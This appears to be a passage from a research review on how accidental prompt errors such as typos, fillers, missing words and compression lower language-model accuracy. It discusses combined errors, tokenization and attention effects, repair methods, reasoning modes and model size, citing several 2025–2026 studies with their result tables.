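Even simple edits can undo each other. If a typo turns "paper" into "paoer" and a second program then deletes a random letter, it may delete the "o" and leave "paer", which has one error instead of two. When Chen and colleagues combined typos with missing letters, their program deleted only characters that the typos hadn't changed.

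Several edits can also fall in the same word, which Hu and colleagues found much more damaging than spreading them out. If two operators each change 10% of words independently, only about 1% of words receive both edits, but at 70% each, 49% do. An interaction that appears only at high rates may therefore come from unreadable words, and it is weak evidence about prompts with ordinary errors.

### A fixed rate puts more errors in longer text

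MulTypo's rate is per word, so an operator that changes a prompt's length also changes how many typos it receives. The clean Miguel question has 22 words, the terse version ("2 pads a week, 30 sheets each. How many sheets in 4 weeks?") has 13 and the casual spoken version has 33. At a rate of 40%, they receive 9, 5 and 13 typos.

When typos are added, the spoken question therefore gets four more than the clean one, although some fall on words like "um" and do no harm. The terse question gets four fewer, but each is more likely to hit a word needed to answer the question.

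Experimenters who add typos and also reword a question can hold either the rate or the number of typos constant. A constant rate is more realistic, since people who write more also make more mistakes. A constant number is better for testing whether the wording makes typos more harmful. Either way, experimenters should report the average number of typos in each condition. MulTypo picks words at random, so the two versions of a question usually get typos in different words. Putting the typos in the same words, where those words survive the rewording, would remove this source of random variation.

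The same arithmetic affects comparisons between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculate the number of edits by multiplying a fixed frequency by the number of places where an edit could go, with a minimum of one edit. HumanEval descriptions average 47 words and MBPP descriptions 18, so the same frequency puts roughly two and a half times as many errors in a HumanEval prompt as in an MBPP prompt.

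The minimum of one edit may also have left some prompts with more errors than intended, despite the halved doses. In a short prompt, half the usual frequency can still round up to one error of each kind. This would explain why the pairs lowered scores slightly more than expected on MBPP (1.3 points on average, against 1.0) and slightly less on HumanEval (1.0 against 1.3).

### Three or more errors

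The number of conditions doubles with every new type of error. Two types need four versions of each question, three need eight and six need 64. HIVE's seventeen operators would need 131,072. Testing only pairs would require fewer conditions, but seventeen operators still form 136 pairs. At the scale of Hu and colleagues' experiment, with five models, six benchmarks and five seeds, those pairs would require almost four million answers, about seven times as many as they collected. Testing an error type at several levels multiplies the total again. Liu and colleagues' 36 versions would become 144 if they added fillers at three rates.

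Three errors also raise a new question, which is whether the triple does anything that the pairs don't already predict. The prediction takes the three pair losses, adds them up and subtracts the three single losses. For ChatGPT in Dong and colleagues' test, this gives:

(32.1 + 28.6 + 33.3) − (17.5 + 24.8 + 14.0) ≈ 37.6

For this one model, the measured loss from combining the error types was 33.5 points. Estimating it from tests of pairs came within 4 points, whereas adding up the losses from each type alone gave 56.4.

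### Choosing which combinations to test

Nobody can test every combination, so the first step is to consider which errors one person would plausibly make in one prompt. Someone typing in a hurry makes typos and leaves words out. A learner of English misspells words and gets articles or verb endings wrong. Someone dictating produces fillers, self-corrections and misheard words. Fillers and neighbouring-key typos are much less likely to occur together, because someone would have to dictate a request and then edit the transcript badly by hand. Schmidtová and colleagues' two profiles follow this approach, which cuts the 136 pairs to a few dozen at most.

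Another approach is to test each error alone, then combine only the most harmful ones. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) does this with edits to multiple-choice questions, such as adding irrelevant options or changing the order of the options. It tests every pair of the most harmful edits in sequence. These edits aren't user errors, but the same procedure would work for typos and fillers.

Its weakness is that it discards errors that are harmless alone. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested instructions about output format, persona and urgency on five models, and found that some that were neutral or even helpful separately caused large losses together. Prompt writers choose such instructions on purpose, so the result may not carry over to accidental errors. Still, the same could happen when one error removes the clue a model needs to repair another, as when shortening the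 Miguel question deletes the correct spelling of "sehets". An experimenter should therefore add a few such pairs to the list even if neither error does much damage alone.

A fractional factorial design saves a lot of work when measuring interactions among four or five error types. Five types have 32 combinations, but a suitable half of them is enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more errors are negligible. That assumption is probably safe at everyday error rates, but it would distort the estimates somewhat at the heavy doses in Dong and colleagues' test, where the result for three combined errors differed from the pairwise prediction by 4 points.

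An experimenter who only wants to know how much ordinary noise lowers performance overall can skip the grid. The program can draw a mixture of errors for each prompt from the proportions found in real writing, as the noise profiles of Náplava and colleagues do. Common combinations then appear more often than rare ones, and a single comparison with the clean prompts gives the total loss. However, this comparison would not show which combination caused a large loss.

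## Why some errors cost more, and whether stronger models absorb them

Two studies that swapped letters in the same set of grade-school maths problems reported average accuracy losses of 2 and 24 percentage points. Part of such a difference comes from how an error breaks up the model's input, and part from what it changes, since a misspelled word is often easy to restore and a wrong number isn't. Researchers have examined models' internal workings to find out why some errors do more damage, and have tested whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, handle errors better.

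### From one wrong letter to several new tokens

A tokenizer keeps "sheets" whole but splits "sehets" because it builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that are common in a large body of text. In training, the model learns an embedding for each token that reflects how people use it. The pieces of "sehets", for instance "se", "he" and "ts", appear in thousands of unrelated words, so their embeddings don't indicate that the word refers to paper.

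Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect in five families of tokenizers by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. At a noise rate of 10%, changing one letter caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits, while deleting one word caused only 1.0 to 1.7.

A model that works on single characters has no word tokens for a typo to break. Tao and colleagues trained one such model and three ordinary ones to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced 10% of the characters at random. The character-based model kept 70% of its score on clean text, and the others kept 49% to 55%. But the number of disturbed tokens understates the harm of missing words. When deleting a word and changing a letter disturbed the same number of tokens, the deletion moved the model's internal representation about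 three times as far.

Models can also rebuild words from their pieces, which helps explain why many single typos have so little effect. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models correctly spelled questions cut into single letters. At each layer, they checked whether the model's internal representations at the letters' positions resembled the embedding of the original word. Depending on the model and benchmark, 51% to 97% of the original tokens reappeared. Removing the rebuilt words from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, but removing them only in the late layers made little difference.

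Gemma 2 9B lost 4 to 8 points on the letter-by-letter questions, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. The share of words each model rebuilt doesn't explain that gap, because Qwen2.5 7B rebuilt fewer words than Llama and lost only 2 to 9 points. The letters were all correct and in order, so the experiment shows that models can join pieces into words but doesn't test whether they can correct a wrong letter.

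### Tokens lost and tokens added

For each altered question in HIVE, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of the original tokens that survived and the share of the new version's tokens that were additions. Across 18 operators, the share that survived correlated with the change in accuracy at +0.79. The share of additions correlated at only −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few operators.

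| Change | Original tokens that survived | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 52.1% | −15.3 |
| Function words removed | 94.2% | −0.2 |
| Fillers added | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| Question moved ahead of the facts | 95.7% | −1.8 |
| Sound-alike words | 99.0% | −0.3 |

The correlation does not depend on compression, the extreme case, and rose to +0.82 without it. But a correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62% of the variation between operators, and the table shows some of the rest. Removing function words and adding fillers left almost the same share of tokens intact, yet the fillers did far more harm.

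The measure also weights every token equally, so losing "of" counts as much as losing "30". It combines the damage from typos, which replace a word's token with unfamiliar pieces that still resemble the word, and from compression, which can delete a fact.

### What the broken pieces do to attention

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how typos cause wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using three random seeds. A program put one typo in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models at two of these rates.

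| Benchmark | Guessing | Clean | Neighbouring key, 10% | Swap, 10% | Neighbouring key, 30% | Swap, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (yes or no, from a passage) | 50% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 50% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| HellaSwag (four continuations) | 25% | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 29.5% | 29.7% |
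| GSM8K (maths) | near 0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 19.1% | 11.2% |

At the 5% rate, which is ordinary for desktop typing, GSM8K accuracy fell to 62.0% with neighbouring-key errors and 54.9% with swaps. At 30%, the models scored no better than chance on PIQA. These losses are much larger than HIVE's at similar rates.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the wrong answers that typos cause to what they call attention diversion. Attention is the set of weights that controls how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The weights add up to 1, so attention given to a misspelled word is unavailable for the rest of the question. In one GSM8K example, typos lengthened the question from 48 tokens to 63, and the pieces of the misspelled words received 67% of the attention in the model's middle layers. The model answered 4, a number copied from the question, when the right answer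 was 14.

However, the amount of diverted attention is a poor predictor of accuracy loss. With swaps in 10% of words, broken pieces received 10% of the attention in Llama and 31% in Qwen, but the two models lost almost the same accuracy on GSM8K (27.8 and 27.6 points). Llama diverted more attention on BoolQ than on GSM8K but lost far less accuracy.

Their control for prompt length also gives the theory mixed support. Swapped letters did less harm than neutral padding, although they added as many new pieces as neighbouring-key typos did, about 8% of the prompt's length. Zhu and colleagues concede that the amount of breakage doesn't determine the size of the loss. They rely instead on an analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, where one standard deviation more breakage nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. But they pooled all four typo rates,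 and a prompt with more typos has both more broken words and more damaged content, so the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with speech. When they rewrote 80 questions in the casual register, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's attention on fillers rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. But training a model to pay less attention to fillers did not recover the lost accuracy, which suggests that the extra attention isn't the main cause.

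### Restoring attention and content

Zhu and colleagues then intervened inside the models to see which part of the damage matters. They ran 100 GSM8K questions clean and with swaps in 10% of words, then repeated the noisy run using the attention pattern from the clean run, its token embeddings, or both. The table shows how many more questions each model got right than in the original noisy run.

| Model | Questions lost to swaps | Clean attention only | Clean content only | Both |
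| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse, because the model then attends to the right place but the pieces there are still broken. In all four models, the effect of restoring both was better than the sum of the separate effects, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of damage can be repaired without the other. Even with both restored, Qwen did worse than with no treatment, perhaps because the intervention is poorly suited to its mix of ordinary attention and a different mechanism.

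In a related test, reducing the attention paid to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points. The models evidently use these word fragments to work out the intended word, so ignoring them would not solve the problem.

The size of the "content" effect is somewhat uncertain because the program could also swap the digits of a number. Restoring the clean embeddings then restores the original number as well as the original spelling, so some answers may have recovered more because of the correct number than because of the repaired words.

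### When the error hits a number

Swapped digits can turn "25 sheets" into "52 sheets", which makes the answer key wrong. HIVE and MulTypo avoid this by leaving numbers unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues let swaps affect numbers. They examined 237 cases in which one of the four models had answered the clean GSM8K question correctly. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap hit a number and 33% when it didn't. After they accounted for whether a number was hit, neither the share of broken tokens nor the amount of diverted attention predicted a wrong answer.

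Damaged numbers probably also explain why, in the main results, swaps lowered scores on GSM8K almost twice as much as neighbouring-key errors did (24.2 points against 12.9), while the two had about the same effect on the three other benchmarks. Swapping the digits of a number nearly always gives another valid number.

They can't explain everything. If, to take an invented share, a quarter of the questions had a damaged number, the total share of wrong answers would be:

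0.25 × 77 + 0.75 × 33 = 44%

Without the extra harm from numbers, it would be 33%, so numbers would account for 11 of the 44 points. That is still much higher than in HIVE, which tested two of the same models. One cause could be that the program also altered other parts of the prompt. Hu and colleagues changed only the question, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they left the answer options and instructions alone. Typos in the options would help explain why accuracy fell almost to chance on PIQA and HellaSwag, where the options make up much of the text.

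A more controlled test supports the view that the location of an error matters. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped letters either in the material needed for the answer or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant text. Errors in the relevant part lowered scores by 21.0 points and errors in the irrelevant part lowered them by 2.5, although both diverted attention.

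### Trying to repair the damage

A spelling checker looks like the obvious remedy. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, along with two alternatives: warning the model that the text might contain errors, and asking it to correct the prompt before answering. They used 100 questions per condition and report the results as percentages of the lost accuracy. Converted into questions, the effects look like this:

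| | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swap | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions lost to typos | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about errors | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model corrects the prompt itself | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spelling checker changed the results by one to four questions in either direction, too few to tell from chance. Asking the model to correct the prompt cut accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting facts in the passage. But altered facts should push accuracy on a yes-or-no test towards 50%, so many of the replies probably weren't in a form the scoring program could read. When the much larger Llama 3.3 70B corrected the prompts instead, it recovered the whole loss from neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ and nothing in the other three conditions.

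They also built a program that looks for damaged words without access to the clean text. It was fairly good at finding them but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and accuracy did not improve significantly for any model on either benchmark. A wrong correction can be worse than a typo, because a fluent wrong word gives no sign of an error. Changed numbers are the extreme case, since a reader who sees "52 sheets" has no reason to suspect that the writer meant 25.

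*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) describes a prompting method that first corrects errors and then guides the model towards the answer. The paper reports smaller losses for several models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini. The method was designed to counter attacks on prompts, so these results may not carry over to everyday typos.

Another approach is to train models on noisy text. Hu and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and trained it to give the same answers to spoken-style versions. Strong training raised accuracy on spoken-style questions from 57.2% to 58.3%, but lowered it on clean questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. Weak training left both nearly unchanged. Tao and colleagues had more success with letter noise. After extra training on noisy text, Qwen2.5 7B classified the sentiment of noisy sentences 5%, 6% and 19% more accurately at noise rates of 10%,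 20% and 30%, with no loss on clean ones. Restoring a misspelled word may be easier to teach than interpreting a rambling sentence.

In Arabic, a misspelling as small as a missing dot can change a word's meaning. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how an Arabic-centred family of models was trained to handle misspellings, using 5,131 examples that pair an altered question with an answer to the intended one. Of 100 checked by hand, 97 were correct. The developers also wrote 10,000 prompts whose misspellings have more than one plausible correction, where the model should ask the user if a guess could mislead, but they left these out of the final training run. Asking the user would also be the best response to a number that looks wrong.

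### Whether reasoning before answering helps

Some models can reason at length before they reply, and users can often turn this on or off. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B both ways on the same 164 GSM8K questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy on clean questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost with each change in each mode.

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
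| --- | --- | --- |
| Random letter | 7.3 | 0 |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compression | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning nearly removed the losses from typing errors, barely affected those from the spoken versions and made those from compression worse. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning can recover from changes that leave the original tokens in place. That fits poorly with the typing-error result, because a random letter destroys the original token of any word it hits. A simpler explanation is that a model with time to reason can work out a misspelled word from its context, but cannot restore a fact that the compressed question left out.

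Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. They gave it 100 questions from each benchmark, with typos in 10% of the words. Without typos, its accuracy was about 91% whether reasoning was off or set to high. Neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high, while swaps lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries early misreadings through more steps.

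The averages hide a very uneven result. This table shows the questions lost out of 100, with a minus sign for a gain.

| Benchmark | Neighbouring key, reasoning off | Neighbouring key, reasoning on | Swap, reasoning off | Swap, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |

With neighbouring-key errors, GPT-5.4 lost 22 more questions out of 400 when it reasoned than when it did not. HellaSwag accounted for 17 of those, and the other three benchmarks, with 300 questions in total, accounted for 5. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss. The claim that reasoning makes typos more harmful therefore depends mostly on HellaSwag, where the answer options may also have contained typos.

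The two studies share only one benchmark, GSM8K, where the treatment of numbers matters most. GPT-5.4 lost 15 questions to swaps, while GPT-5.2 lost 5.8 points at a typo rate of 70% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used MulTypo. These results are hard to reconcile unless damaged numbers caused most of GPT-5.4's loss. Unprotected numbers don't by themselves explain why reasoning increased the loss, by 5 questions for neighbouring keys and 8 for swaps, since they affect the model with and without reasoning. Those increases come from a single sample of 100 questions.

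Hu and colleagues' evidence is thin too, because it covers one small model and the improvement for neighbouring-key typos amounts to about eight questions out of 164. At HIVE's noise floor, about 12 answers would flip between identical runs of that size. Hu and colleagues themselves advise readers to trust the order of the results, not the exact values. On balance, their design is the better test of whether reasoning helps with misspelled words, because the altered questions kept their original answers. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that reasoning won't make up for a wrong number in the prompt.

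Asking a model to write out its steps is an older form of the same idea. When Zhu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its GSM8K accuracy on clean questions rose from 42% to 90%. Swaps lowered accuracy by 20 points with the steps, to 70%, and by only 2 points without them, to 40%. Despite the larger loss, the model was still much more accurate with the steps.

Reasoning doesn't always help with spelling itself either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on tasks that involve manipulating characters, without typos in the prompts. With one worked example, Qwen3.6 27B scored higher with its thinking mode off, and thinking mode made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on the four tasks where it scored near the top of the scale with the mode on or off.

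### Larger and newer models

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* concludes that larger models are more robust, because the relative loss at a 10% typo rate shrank with size in the Gemma and OLMo families. The same figures in percentage points look different:

| Family | Points lost: small | Points lost: medium | Points lost: large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
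| Gemma 3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Typos lowered the larger models' scores by about as many points as the smaller models', although the larger models answered many more questions correctly with or without typos. The smallest Gemma scored about 24 on clean text and the largest about 61, so a loss of a little over 2 points is about a tenth of the smallest model's score and a twenty-fifth of the largest's. A small model's score also has less room to fall on multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone gets some answers right.

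Stronger models have a clearer advantage at higher error rates. Zhu and colleagues found that 10% swaps on GSM8K lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 13 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 28. Neighbouring-key errors lowered the larger model's score by 1 point and the smaller one's by 18. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 lost about a third as many points to heavy typos as Llama 3 8B did.

Other recent studies find exceptions. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that the small Phi-3.5-mini had the biggest drop on MMLU, but the larger Phi-4 had the biggest drop, 9.8%, on a set of reasoning puzzles. It concludes that robustness depends on both the model and the dataset. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text and found that keyboard typos at the higher of two intensities lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the probabilities they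 assigned to their answers did not become steadier, which matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide which answers to check.

Studies that mostly use classification tasks tend to find models robust. Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text*, concluded that generative models handle noisy text quite well, unlike older models such as BERT. Joshi (2026) reached a similar conclusion for health tasks in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reporting that performance was stable (a loss of less than 5%) or better in 151 of 270 comparisons. Deleting words did more harm than typos or sound-alikes. One of the three models was the older BlueBERT, so the total doesn't reflect only current assistants.

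Some of the improvements are also misleading. One medical abstract in Joshi's study was about gallbladder cancer, and the answer key classed it as a digestive disease. The model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour) until the program garbled words such as "cancer". It then gave the expected label, and the score went up, because the typos had hidden the most important word in the text.

Evidence on the newest systems is scarce. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus lost about as much to word-level changes as open-weight models did, though the prompts were heavily altered. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multi-turn scientific problems and found that those with higher accuracy on unaltered problems could lose more when a problem was altered along the way. Its 13 kinds of alteration include missing conditions and false premises, but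 no typing errors. GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest closed model with published results on typos, so it is unclear whether its successors handle them better.
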